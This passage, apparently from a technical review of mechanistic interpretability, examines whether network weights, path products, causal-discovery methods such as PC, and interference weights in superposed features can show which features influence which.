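A small entry is informative too. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, prove that if the slope of the nonlinearity never exceeds 1, as with ReLU, changing a unit by some amount changes the output by at most that amount times the sum of the path products between them. So a tiny sum proves that the influence is tiny, at least in an ordinary stack of layers. (In an attention head, the amount passed along varies with the input, so this bound doesn't apply directly.)

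A large sum of absolute path products proves much less, because products with opposite signs can cancel. In the small network, where $t = \text{ReLU}(2a - 2b)$, the absolute path products from $x$ to $t$ add up to $2 + 2 = 4$. The signed products add up to $2 - 2 = 0$, and the true effect is zero. The gap tends to widen with depth. In a linear network whose weights all have the same size but random signs, the absolute sum exceeds the typical size of the signed sum by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$ for each layer of $n$ units that the paths cross. The factor is about 32 for one layer of 1,000 units and about 32,000 for three such layers.

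Keeping the signs doesn't solve the problem in general, because the signed sum is exact only where every unit on the paths responds linearly. A ReLU unit that computes $\text{ReLU}(x - 5)$ outputs 0 when $x$ is between 0 and 1, however large its outgoing weight. A sigmoid unit that computes $\sigma(5x + 10)$ is saturated over the same range, so its output changes by less than 0.00005 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, despite the weight of 5. Lachapelle and colleagues give cancelling paths and saturated neurons as two reasons why an entry of $C$ can be well above zero while the output hardly depends on the input.

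Cancellation may also be common in language models. Elhage and colleagues found MLP neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, and attention heads that seem to write back the negative of what they read. They suggest these components clear space in the residual stream. If an early feature writes a vector and a middle layer erases it, a late feature can have a large virtual weight from the early feature and still receive nothing from it.

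### Causal graphs from network weights

Some statisticians use network weights to find out which variables in a system outside the network cause which others. They train one network per variable to predict it from all the rest, and draw an arrow from $X_i$ to $X_j$ if the network for $X_j$ uses $X_i$. A penalty in training keeps the arrows from forming a cycle. Computing the penalty requires a number for each possible arrow that is zero when the network doesn't use that input.

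Lachapelle and colleagues' method, GraN-DAG, uses the sum of path products. NOTEARS-MLP, which Zheng, Dan and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Learning Sparse Nonparametric DAGs*, needs only the first layer. It scores input $k$ by the length of the $k$th column of the first weight matrix, since an input whose first-layer weights are all zero has no path to the output. Zheng and colleagues also prove that if a network's output doesn't depend on input $k$, setting that column to zero leaves the function unchanged, so requiring a zero column excludes no function that is independent of input $k$. The proof is that zeroing the column has the same effect as replacing input $k$ with zero, which can't change the output.

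The theorem shows that a network with a zero column *could* compute the function, but the trained network may not have such a column. Waxman, Butler and Djurić (2024), in *DAGMA-DCE*, state that the derivative with respect to an input is zero everywhere if and only if all first-layer weights from that input are zero. The "only if" is false for individual networks. In the small network, $t$ is constant although both first-layer weights from $x$ are nonzero.

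In practice, exact zeros are rare, so the results depend heavily on the cutoff. Lachapelle and colleagues tested GraN-DAG on simulated systems of 50 variables with about 50 true arrows. Before filtering, the estimated graphs had on average 1,087 missing, extra or reversed arrows, when a graph without cycles can have at most 1,225 arrows. These graphs had the order of the variables mostly right but included almost every possible arrow. Deleting arrows with a path-product sum below 0.3 cut the errors to 29. Using significance tests on the data instead cut them to 12, and to 6 when another data-based step first narrowed down the candidates. The path products did carry information, but the method relied mostly on the statistical tests to tell real arrows from spurious ones.

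When GraN-DAG removes arrows to break cycles, it ranks them by the average absolute derivative over the data, because Lachapelle and colleagues found that this worked better than ranking by path products. Derivatives account for cancellation and saturation because they measure how the network responds at the inputs it receives.

Waxman and colleagues compared the two kinds of measure on simulated data. They first used a linear system of 10 variables, in which the true strength of each arrow is its coefficient. A method based on first-layer weights found every true arrow and one false one, but its strength estimates had no clear relation to the coefficients. A version that used the root-mean-square derivative found every arrow, and its estimates were much closer to the coefficients. On nonlinear data, the two methods also ranked the arrows differently, with rank correlations of 0.53 for one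 type of system and 0.74 for another.

More recent methods have also moved from weights to derivatives. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *A Gradient-based Causal Discovery Framework with Applications to Complex Industrial Processes*, penalise the gradients between inputs and outputs instead of the first-layer weights. *Geometry-aware neural causal discovery for large-scale spatiotemporal systems* (2026) uses the Jacobian of a trained predictor and describes the result as the fitted model's sensitivity, which is a causal effect in the outside system only under further assumptions. Even with better measures of the network, researchers still need enough data. *Since Faithfulness Fails* (2025) reports that neural methods couldn't reliably tell real arrows from absent ones, even in small graphs with fairly large samples. The need for data matters less when researchers are studying the network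 itself, because they can query its function as often as they like.

### Interactions between inputs

Tsang and colleagues studied the narrower question of whether weights show which inputs act jointly on the output. Two inputs interact if the function can't be written as a sum of two parts, one that leaves out the first input and one that leaves out the second. For example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact in $x_1 x_2$ but not in $x_1 + x_2^2$. Only a nonlinear unit that receives both inputs can create an interaction, so interacting inputs must have paths to at least one common hidden unit. The converse is again false, because interactions created by different units can cancel. With $u = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, the units $\text{ReLU}(u)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-u)$ each create an interaction, but $\text{ReLU}(u) - \text{ReLU}(-u) = u$, which has none.

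Since almost all inputs in a dense network share hidden units, Tsang and colleagues score each pair by strength. Their method, Neural Interaction Detection, gives inputs $j$ and $k$ the score

$$\omega_{jk} = \sum_i z_i \,\min\big(|W^{(1)}_{ij}|,\, |W^{(1)}_{ik}|\big)$$

where $i$ runs over the units of the first hidden layer and $z_i$ is the sum of path products from unit $i$ to the output. The minimum ensures that a unit counts only if both inputs have sizeable weights into it.

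They tested the scores on ten made-up functions of ten variables, with 30,000 data points for each. The networks had four hidden layers of ReLU units, and a penalty on absolute weights pushed unneeded ones towards zero. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a truly interacting pair gets a higher score than a non-interacting one. The average AUC was 0.92, against 0.87 for Additive Groves, a leading method based on regression trees, and 0.70 to 0.76 for three other statistical methods. In another test, with 1,000 variables and 950 interacting pairs, the AUC was 0.984.

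These are the best results for reading weights alone among the methods in this section, though the test was somewhat favourable because Tsang and colleagues chose the minimum, rather than one of five other kinds of average, for doing best on the same ten functions. One of the functions contains the term $\sqrt{x_8^2 + x_9^2 + x_{10}^2}$, which is close to a sum of three separate curves. When Tsang and colleagues added small networks that each took a single variable as input, these learned the term as separate curves, and the AUC for that function fell from 0.98 to 0.70. So the scores partly reflect which approximation the network happened to learn.

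The real datasets had no list of true interactions to check against, but the results were plausible. For instance, the strongest pair in a model of California house prices was longitude and latitude. Tsang and colleagues warn that correlated inputs can make the method report false interactions or miss real ones. Features inside a language model are often correlated, and developers don't usually train these models with a penalty that makes weights sparse. This success is therefore weak evidence that the approach would work on a language model.

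### The same function with different weights

The function a network computes also doesn't determine the size of a weight, which is a problem even if that size is read with perfect accuracy. For any positive $c$, $\text{ReLU}(cu) = c\,\text{ReLU}(u)$. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 therefore changes nothing in the rest of the network. Waxman and colleagues use this property to show that first-layer weights can be given any positive size without changing the function.

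In the small network, $a$ could be $\text{ReLU}(10x)$ with a weight of 0.2 into $t$. Its weight would then be a tenth the size of $b$'s, but ablating either unit would have the same effect as before. The attribution from $a$ to $t$ at $x = 1$ would also still be 2, because the activation is ten times larger. But setting $a$ to a particular number can have a different effect. At $x = 1$, setting $a$ to 2 switches $t$ on in the original network but leaves it at 0 in the rescaled one, because 2 is now a low value for $a$.

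Training can favour one scale over the others. For instance, a penalty on squared weights is smallest when a unit's incoming and outgoing weight vectors have the same length. But the scale then results from the penalty rather than from the function the network computes.

Many current language models use a different kind of MLP, SwiGLU, which has the same freedom. Each neuron multiplies a nonlinear gate by a second, linear function of the input. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that multiplying the weights of the linear part by $c$ and dividing the neuron's output weights by $c$ leaves the network's function unchanged. Since $c$ can be negative, the sign of a neuron's output weights can only be interpreted together with its input weights.

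Attention heads allow much larger changes. As *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) explains, one can multiply a head's query matrix by any invertible matrix $M$ and undo this in the key matrix:

$$W_Q \to M W_Q, \qquad W_K \to (M^{T})^{-1} W_K, \qquad W_Q^T W_K \text{ unchanged}$$

*Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) gives the corresponding change for values and outputs, which leaves $W_O W_V$ the same. So a single coordinate of a query or value has no fixed meaning.

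Rotary position embeddings, which many models use to encode word order by rotating queries and keys, restrict the first of these freedoms. According to *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026), they leave one free number per dimension of the head, so 128 instead of 16,384 for a head with 128 dimensions. The QK circuit also becomes a family of matrices, $W_Q^T R(\tau) W_K$, with a different rotation $R(\tau)$ for each distance $\tau$ between tokens. Rotary embeddings don't reduce the freedom in values and outputs.

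These freedoms can affect practical decisions, such as which keys to discard to save memory. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) examines a rule that discards keys that point in nearly the same direction as others. Under this rule, two versions of a model that compute the same function can discard different keys. A rule based on how much the attention scores would change discards the same keys in both versions.

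| Change that preserves the model's function | What it alters | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias up, and its outgoing weights down | The unit's weights and activation | Path products through the unit; activation times outgoing weight |
| Rotating the residual stream | The entries of every matrix that reads from it or writes to it | Virtual weights |
| Changing a head's query and key matrices together | Individual queries and keys | The QK product and the attention pattern |
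| Changing a head's value and output matrices together | Individual values | The OV product |

Some of the surviving quantities still depend on a choice of scale. Rescaling a ReLU unit doesn't change path products that pass through it, but it does change those that start or end there. The same is true of transcoder features. Multiplying a feature's encoder vector and encoder bias by ten and dividing its decoder vector by ten leaves the transcoder's output the same but divides all the virtual weights out of that feature by ten. Comparing virtual weights therefore requires a common scale, such as each feature's typical activation.

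Elhage and colleagues note that the QK circuit has a similar problem because its entries aren't comparable between different queries. Adding the same amount to all of a query's scores doesn't change the softmax, so only the differences between scores for the same query matter.

Surviving these changes doesn't prove influence either. If the weights from $a$ and $b$ into $t$ were 200 and −200, $t$ would still be 0 for every $x$, even though the absolute path products from $x$ to $t$ would add up to 400. Interference weights also survive all the changes in the table.

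### Normalisation layers

Transformers contain one more kind of operation, which weakens even the inference from zeros. Before a layer reads the residual stream, a normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard size. The common version called RMSNorm computes

$$\text{norm}(r)_i = g_i\, \frac{r_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_j r_j^2}}$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and the $g_i$ are learned constants. (One can move these constants into the next weight matrix. What remains is unaffected by rotations of the stream, as *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) notes, so the second row of the table still holds.) The denominator contains everything that earlier components have written at that token position. Anything that makes the vector longer therefore shrinks what the layer receives from everything else.

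Suppose features $s$ and $u$ write in perpendicular directions, and a later feature $t$ reads only the direction of $u$. The virtual weight from $s$ to $t$ is then zero. For simplicity, normalize by dividing by the vector's length. This differs from the denominator above only by a constant factor. Let $u$ have strength 3. If $s$ is off, the length is 3 and $t$ receives $3/3 = 1$. If $s$ has strength 4, the length is 5 and $t$ receives $3/5 = 0.6$. So $s$ reduces the input to $t$ by 40% even though their virtual weight is zero.

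The rule about missing paths still holds, but the paths must include those through the normalisation denominator. Almost every component that writes at a position then has a path to every later layer that reads there, so a zero virtual weight no longer proves that there is no influence. Elhage and colleagues left normalisation out of their equations because it can be merged into neighbouring weights "up to a variable scaling", but $s$ affects $t$ through that scaling. Attribution graphs hold the scaling and the attention patterns fixed, so a zero there does rule out a direct effect, but only in this simplified version of the model.

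A feature's influence through normalization depends on its share of the vector's length. If a feature is perpendicular to everything else in the stream and contributes 1% of the squared length, removing it makes everything else about 0.5% larger. At 36%, everything else becomes 25% larger. Because normalization multiplies all the remaining contributions by the same factor, this rescaling can switch a ReLU unit on or off only if the unit has a bias. Otherwise, it can change only the size of the unit's activation. In an attention head, a smaller query brings the scores closer together and spreads attention more evenly, so a feature can change how much the head takes from each position even if its own weight into the head is zero.

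## Can conditional-independence tests recover influence from activations?

The effect of a weight depends on the activations around it, so reading the activations might avoid some of the problems with reading weights. Researchers could record many features over many inputs, test which features are independent given others, and use the results to infer which features influence which. Statisticians call this approach constraint-based causal discovery. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) explains that it is attractive when experiments are difficult or expensive but passively collected data is abundant.

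### The PC algorithm

Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour published one of the oldest of these methods in 1991, and it takes its name, PC, from their first names. It has four steps:

1. Draw an undirected edge between every pair of variables.
2. Test each pair for independence, first with nothing given, then given each single neighbour of either variable, then given each pair of neighbours, and so on. Whenever some set of variables makes the pair independent, delete the edge between them and record the set.
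3. Look for a variable Z with two neighbours, X and Y, that aren't neighbours of each other. If Z wasn't in the set that made X and Y independent, draw arrows from both into Z. This makes Z a collider.
4. Direct as many of the remaining edges as possible without creating new colliders or cycles.

*Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* illustrates the procedure with a four-variable graph that PC recovers in full. X and Y are independent causes of Z, and Z causes W. PC starts with all six possible edges. It deletes X–Y because X and Y are independent, then deletes X–W and Y–W because X and Y are each independent of W given Z. Since X and Y are independent without conditioning on Z, the X–Z and Y–Z edges must both point into Z. The Z–W edge must then point to W, because an arrow from W to Z would make Z a collider between X and W, and X and W would not be independent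 given Z.

Conditional-independence tests can't always recover influence from activations. For a chain of three variables, the PC algorithm, which uses these tests to infer a causal graph, finds the two edges but not their directions, because several causal graphs produce the same independences. This matters less in a neural network, where the order of the layers already gives the direction.

PC depends on three assumptions. The causal Markov condition requires each variable to be independent of everything it doesn't affect, given its direct causes. Faithfulness, the converse, requires that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. The third assumption is that there are no hidden common causes, which are unrecorded variables that influence two or more recorded ones. PC also needs reliable tests of conditional independence. Partial correlations are a common choice,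 but they can give wrong results when variables are far from normally distributed, as ReLU activations are.

The Markov condition holds in a neural network if the recorded variables include the whole input, because each unit's inputs fully determine its value. But this determinism also breaks the faithfulness assumption.

### Deterministic layers

Consider a chain in which the first step is exact and only the second is noisy:

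$$h = 2x, \qquad y = h + \varepsilon$$

All three pairs are correlated, so PC keeps every edge when it tests without conditioning. It then finds that $x$ and $y$ are independent given $h$ and correctly deletes the edge between them. But $h$ and $y$ are also independent given $x$, because fixing $x$ fixes $h$, and a constant is independent of every variable. PC therefore deletes the edge between $h$ and $y$ too, leaving only the edge between $x$ and $h$, even though raising $h$ by 1 raises $y$ by 1. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) uses a chain like this to explain why PC is unsound when some relationships are deterministic.

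PC fails in the same way if $h = \text{ReLU}(x)$, but the data then contain a clue. ReLU isn't invertible, so $h$ doesn't determine $x$, and the independence of $x$ and $y$ given $h$ is informative. The independence of $h$ and $y$ given $x$ is not, because $x$ determines $h$, so it would hold whether or not $h$ influenced $y$. If $h = 2x$, each variable determines the other, so neither independence is informative and no amount of passive data could show which of them influences $y$.

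A trained network usually has no noise in the second step either. Suppose $y = 3h$. Each of the three variables now determines the other two, so any pair is independent given the third. PC deletes two of the edges and then stops, because neither variable in the last pair has another neighbour to condition on. Which edge survives depends on the order of the tests, and it can be $x$–$y$, which isn't a connection in the network. *Scalable Causal Structure Learning* describes a variant, PC-stable, that removes this dependence on order by postponing deletions to the end of each stage. In this example, it deletes all three edges.

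Knowing the order of the layers doesn't solve this problem. *On the Logic of Causal Models* (Geiger and Pearl, 1988) describes how to build a graph when the order is known. For each variable, the procedure finds a smallest set of earlier variables that, when conditioned on, makes it independent of the other earlier ones, and draws arrows to it from that set. In the chain, both $\{x\}$ and $\{h\}$ qualify as the set for $y$, so the procedure can draw the arrow to $y$ from either $x$ or $h$.

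The test could condition only on the other units in $h$'s layer, leaving out $x$. This would work in a plain stack of layers, as long as those units don't jointly determine $h$. But the test would then show whether $y$ depends on $h$ when $y$'s other inputs are fixed, which the weight from $h$ to $y$ already shows.

### Separation rules and repairs

Statisticians use a rule called d-separation to read independences off a causal graph. Conditioning on a variable blocks every path through it, except paths on which it is a collider, meaning that the arrows on both sides point into it. A collider blocks a path unless we condition on it or one of its descendants. If every path between two variables is blocked, they are d-separated, and they are independent given the conditioned variables in any distribution that satisfies the Markov condition.

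Deterministic variables produce further independences that this rule misses. Geiger and Pearl give an extended version in which a path is also blocked if the given variables determine any variable on it, including its endpoints. *Identifying Independence in Bayesian Networks* (Geiger, Verma and Pearl, 1990) calls the extended rule D-separation, with a capital D, and gives an efficient algorithm for networks with functional dependencies. In the chain, $x$ determines $h$, so giving $x$ blocks the path from $h$ to $y$. Given a neural network's whole input, the extended rule implies that every pair of units is independent, whatever the weights are.

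D-separation starts from a known graph, whereas causal discovery has to find one. Still, the rule shows that a test result should be ignored when the given variables determine one of the two being tested. Several fixes for causal discovery use this idea, and *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) reviews some of the earlier ones. One approach removes all deterministic variables, which in a neural network would remove every hidden unit. Another looks for variables that carry the same information about a third, as $x$ and $h$ do about $y$.

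Li, Dai and colleagues (2024) go further in *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations* with a method called DGES. It first looks for clusters of variables in which some determine others. It then builds a graph greedily, adding edges that improve the fit and ignoring any independence that results only from determinism. This leaves too many edges, so it finishes with an exhaustive search around the clusters for the sparsest adequate graph.

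One test used US census data with 3,000 records and five variables: age, sex, occupation, annual income and adjusted annual income. In the year used, adjusted income was unadjusted income times a constant. PC connected the two incomes only to each other, just as it left $y$ isolated in the chain. DGES connected them to the other three variables, but the details look arbitrary. It linked age and sex to adjusted income and occupation to unadjusted income, and it drew an arrow from adjusted to unadjusted income, the reverse of how adjusted income is calculated. Since each income is a multiple of the other, the data couldn't have determined any of these details.

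The method's guarantee is also of little use for neural networks. It covers edges with at least one noisy endpoint, but not edges inside a deterministic cluster. If researchers record a network completely, every unit belongs to a cluster, so the guarantee covers none of the edges. It doesn't cover the chain with a noisy $y$ either, because it requires $y$ to have fewer causes in the cluster than the cluster's size minus one, and here $y$ has one cause in a cluster of two. The graphs $x$–$h$–$y$ and $h$–$x$–$y$ both fit the independences with two edges, so a search for the sparsest graph can't distinguish them.

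*Efficient Neural Causal Discovery without Acyclicity Constraints* (2021) concludes that only interventional data can identify deterministic variables, because intervening on one removes its dependence on its parents. In the chain, if we set $h$ by hand and leave $x$ alone, we can see which of them $y$ follows.

### Near-cancellation

Faithfulness can also fail in noisy systems, when effects cancel. In the linear network from the discussion of Gaussian models, two connected units were independent given a third unit that both fed into, so PC would delete a real edge. The usual defence of assuming faithfulness is that exact cancellation has probability zero if the weights come from a continuous distribution.

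But with a finite sample, a test can't distinguish a tiny partial correlation from zero. Detecting one of size $\lambda$ takes roughly $1/\lambda^2$ samples, or about a million for 0.001. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, therefore asked how often a system comes *close* to violating faithfulness, meaning that at least one partial correlation that should be nonzero is smaller than $\lambda$. They generated random linear systems with weights spread evenly between −1 and 1 and independent noise on every variable. For systems of 10 variables with two neighbours each on average, the proportions were:

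| Threshold $\lambda$ | Systems with a near-violation |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | nearly all |
| 0.01 | about 90% |
| 0.001 | about 70% |

The proportion increased with the number of variables and the density of the graph. PC doesn't need every partial correlation to be large, but counting only those that matter for finding edges lowered the proportions only slightly.

One of the structures they analysed resembles a small neural network, with one input feeding a row of hidden units that all feed one output. For $p$ variables in total, they proved that the proportion of near-violations is at least

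$$1 - (1-\lambda)^{(p-2)(2^{p-3}+1)}$$

With ten hidden units and a threshold of 0.001, this comes to more than 99%. Keeping all the weights well away from zero made near-violations much rarer in sparser graphs, such as trees, but made hardly any difference in this layered graph, because large effects along different paths can still cancel.

These figures overstate the difficulty for neural networks in one respect, because the order of the variables is known. Uhler and colleagues point out that with a known order, the problem reduces to checking whether each weight is zero, and faithfulness isn't an issue. Researchers can also get more samples easily by running the model on more text. But near-violations of faithfulness become more common when more of the weights are close to zero.

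Near-determinism is harder to avoid, because it weakens even the test for a single weight. Suppose $x$ has variance 1, $h$ equals $x$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and $y$ equals $h$ plus noise with variance 1. The partial correlation of $h$ and $y$ given $x$ is only 0.01, although $h$ fully determines the predictable part of $y$. A test at the usual 5% level would need about 40,000 samples to have a 50% chance of detecting it. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) predicts such relationships wherever variables are nearly indistinguishable, such as neighbouring points on a climate grid. The residual stream could easily produce them too, because it carries an early layer's output to later layers, where separate dictionaries may each have a feature for it.

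### Missing features and too many tests

Determinism is less of a problem if researchers record only some of the features, since the unrecorded ones then act as noise. But unrecorded features can also be hidden common causes, which violates the assumption that there are none. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) describes such violations as inevitable in practice, because nobody can observe every variable.

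For example, suppose nobody records $x$ in the four-number network. In the remaining data, $t$ is constant, and $a$ and $b$ are perfectly correlated. PC returns one edge, $a$–$b$, which doesn't exist in the network, and omits the connections from $a$ and $b$ to $t$.

Sparse autoencoders make hidden causes likely because they reconstruct activations imperfectly, and what they leave out may include features that influence several recorded ones. The FCI algorithm allows for hidden common causes but still assumes faithfulness. Recording more features reduces the problem of hidden causes but makes it more likely that some features determine others.

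The number of tests is another obstacle. A dictionary of 10,000 features has about 50 million pairs. Testing each pair conditional on each other feature would take about 500 billion tests, and conditioning on two features at a time would take about 2.5 quadrillion. PC needs fewer because it deletes edges as it goes and conditions only on neighbours. *Reconstruction of gene networks using prior knowledge* notes that the number of neighbours shrinks as the algorithm proceeds. But the first round alone takes 50 million tests. If all the features were independent, a 5% false-positive rate would leave about 2.5 million edges after that round.

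Learned features are also rarely active. Two independent features that are each active on one token in 10,000 would be active together on about ten tokens in a billion. Testing their dependence given a third feature would divide those ten cases further.

### Graphs learned from trained networks

*When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that builds a graph over the features of a single language-model layer without independence tests. The method trains a sparse autoencoder and the graph together. A set of features qualifies as the parents of a child feature if all of them are usually active when the child is and their combined contribution to the activation vector resembles the child's. The child must also improve the reconstruction beyond what its parents achieve. Where the errors keep pointing in the same direction, the method adds a new feature, on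 the assumption that one was missing.

Shen and colleagues recovered the correct parents for every feature in a toy model, but they warn that coactivation, similar directions and redundancy can all produce spurious parents. The arrows from parent to child run from broad concepts to more specific ones and don't represent influence. Features read from the same activation vector can't influence one another within that layer, so overwriting a parent there wouldn't change the child. Adding or ablating the study's features affected the model more strongly than adding or ablating ordinary features, but this doesn't test the arrows between them.

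In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) used interventions to learn a causal graph. They assume that neurons influence one another through a few shared factors, each of which summarises some neurons in earlier layers and affects some in later ones. Their algorithm looks for the factors and links that best predict each neuron's activation, both when the network runs normally and when another neuron has been overwritten.

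They applied it to five small networks that had learned to tell whether numbers up to a million are divisible by 6. Each network had 96 hidden neurons in three layers. The researchers overwrote one neuron at a time with a value it had taken on some other input, ran 500 inputs for each neuron and recorded everything downstream. This gave 48,000 samples with interventions, and they added 200,000 samples without interventions.

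The paper compared the learned factors with concepts a person would probably use to solve the task, such as divisibility by 2 and by 3. On a measure of nonlinear dependence from 0 to 1, the best matches averaged 0.72, against 0.07 for irrelevant concepts such as divisibility by 7. Most of this success came from divisibility by 2, which scored 0.88. Divisibility by 3 scored only 0.32, and the sum of the digits scored 0.16, barely more than the 0.14 for divisibility by 5, which was supposed to be irrelevant. The networks may not have used the digit sum.

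The result shows that the factors carry meaningful information, but not that the learned links predict what interventions do. Saulus and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether changing a factor changes the network's behaviour as expected. Their proof that the method can find the right graph assumes no hidden common causes and faithfulness, which a deterministic network violates. Interventions in the data may compensate for this violation, but the proof doesn't show that they do.

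Interventions also scale better than independence tests. Overwriting one feature shows its effect on every later feature at once, so the number of runs grows with the number of features rather than the number of pairs. At 500 inputs per feature, a dictionary of 10,000 features would take 5 million runs. These runs would measure total effects and could miss effects that appear only when several features change together, as with the six neurons that promote vowels after "an".

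### How the tests compare with weights

Independence tests do have two advantages over weights. First, they take account of which activations occur. For example, the activations show that $t$ never varies, even though the weight of +2 from $a$ to $t$ looks important. Second, the tests don't depend on the arbitrary scale of a ReLU unit, since rescaling its activation leaves every independence the same.

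But because the tests depend on data, their results also apply only to the kind of input that researchers sampled. Two features can be independent in news articles and strongly dependent in computer code. By contrast, if no path of weights leads from one feature to another, the first cannot influence the second, whatever the input.

Weights also show the location and direction of a connection, whereas a dependence between two features could come from a direct connection, a long chain through other layers or a common cause. Independence tests try to separate these cases by holding other variables fixed, and determinism and missing features cause the most trouble at this step. Even a correct graph from PC would contain only edges and arrows, not the sign or size of any effect.

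## Why can two features be strongly connected and have no effect on each other?

Many virtual weights between learned features are interference weights, which exist only because feature directions overlap and which either do nothing for the model's behaviour or harm it. This makes weights harder to read, because a large virtual weight may not be one the network uses.

### How overlap creates weights

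The small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained to compress and rebuild features compute

$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

Here $x$ contains the strengths of $n$ features, and $h$ has only $m$ numbers. Column $i$ of $W$, written $w_i$, is both the direction in which the network writes feature $i$ and the direction along which it reads the feature back. Multiplying the two steps together gives the virtual weight from input feature $j$ to output feature $i$:

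$$U = W^T W, \qquad U_{ij} = w_i \cdot w_j$$

The task is to copy each feature, so the ideal $U$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. If $n$ is larger than $m$, no choice of $W$ produces this matrix, because it has rank $n$ and a product that passes through $m$ numbers has rank at most $m$.

We can also work out how large the unwanted entries must be. Suppose every direction has length 1. The diagonal of $U$ then sums to $n$, and so do its eigenvalues, of which at most $m$ are nonzero. The squared entries of $U$ add up to the same total as the squared eigenvalues, and this total is smallest when $m$ eigenvalues equal $n/m$. It is therefore at least $n^2/m$. Subtracting the $n$ ones on the diagonal and averaging over the other $n(n-1)$ entries gives

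$$\text{root-mean-square overlap} \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}}$$

For 100 features in 20 dimensions, this is 0.20. Training can move the overlap from some pairs to others, but it can't remove it.

The smallest interesting case has five features in a plane. Elhage and colleagues found that training arranges them as a regular pentagon when all five are equally important and equally rare. Each feature is 72° from its two neighbours and 144° from the other two, so the cosines are about 0.31 and −0.81. Suppose each feature is either on (1) or off (0). If the squared length of each direction is 1.447 and each bias is −0.447, the network reproduces any single feature perfectly. The virtual weights are 1.447 from a feature to itself, 0.447 to each neighbour and −1.171 to each of the other two. The table numbers the features in order around the pentagon and shows what happens when one or two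 are on.

| Features on | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weight from feature 1 to output 3 is −1.171, almost as large in magnitude as the weight from feature 1 to itself. But when feature 1 is on alone, deleting this weight changes nothing, because output 3 is 0 either way. The ReLU removes negative overlap, and the bias removes small positive overlap. The weight matters only when features 1 and 3 are on together. Outputs 1 and 3 are then both 0, and output 2 is positive even though feature 2 is off. If each feature is on independently for 2% of inputs, this pair is on together for 0.04% of them, so the error adds little to the average loss.

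The largest weights may connect features that are never active on the same input. Olah and colleagues tested a network with two sets of 100 features, in which every input used features from only one set. The virtual weights between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. A negative weight between two features that are never active together does not increase the loss, so training does not push it toward zero.

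In a language model, the layers on both sides of a connection have overlapping features, and the weights between them pass through the same few dimensions. Olah and colleagues call this weight superposition. Finding the correct features doesn't solve the problem, because their directions still overlap.

Sorting weights by size can make this problem worse. Two random directions in 256 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.06 in absolute value, but among 4,096 random directions, the one closest to a given feature will have a cosine of about 0.2. The top of a sorted list can therefore consist of chance overlaps, especially if the feature has few real connections.

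### A toy model with known answers

Researchers at Anthropic first noticed signs of interference weights in a trained language model. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, had used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from a one-layer transformer. Each feature has a virtual weight to every logit. When the researchers compared these weights between two separately trained models, some agreed closely, but many did not.

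Olah and colleagues reproduced this pattern in the copying network, with 100 features in 20 dimensions and each feature active on 2% of inputs. The task requires only the weights from each feature to itself, so the real weights are known. The team trained two networks from different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. This makes sense because both networks learned the same task but arranged the features differently. These networks hadn't finished training. With full training, the real weights matched perfectly and the interference weights became more regular, but the interference weights still differed between networks.

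In the copying network, one could find the real weights by simply ignoring the small ones. That didn't work for the language model. For a feature that responded to base64, a way of writing data as text, the real and interference weights overlapped in size. Olah and colleagues therefore built a harder toy model, in which a network approximates

$$y = \text{ReLU}(Ax + v)$$

Here $A$ is a sparse matrix that connects 128 features in eight separate blocks, with about 10% of the entries in each block nonzero, and $v$ is −0.1 for every output. The network has to pass the features through only 16 dimensions. Its real and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff separated them. This realistic pattern didn't last when training ran to convergence.

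*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* gives two main definitions of an interference weight. One compares the network with an ideal version that has enough dimensions for every feature, and counts the difference between actual and ideal weights as interference. The other asks how much the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, would rise if one deleted a single virtual weight:

$$\Delta L(U_{ij}) = L(U_{ij} \text{ set to } 0) - L$$

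If the loss wouldn't rise, the weight is interference.

The two definitions can classify the same weight differently. Suppose the ideal weight is 1 and compression has shrunk it to 0.7. Under the first definition, the missing 0.3 is interference. Under the second, the whole weight is real because deleting it would hurt the model's performance. A weight that arose by accident but helps slightly is interference under the first definition and real under the second.

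Both definitions take a lot of computation to apply. A dictionary of 10 million features has 100 trillion pairs, and the second definition requires a test for each. The first also assumes that one can find the ideal weights. Further training of the expanded network might reveal them, but Olah and colleagues warn that it could also change the features or add connections that the original network never had.

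Observed weights also may not be simple sums of real and interfering parts. Olah and colleagues give the example of a network that must double two features but has only one dimension for both. It can store the first as a positive number and the second as a negative number, then double both with a single weight of 2, which is not the sum of a separate weight of 2 for each feature.

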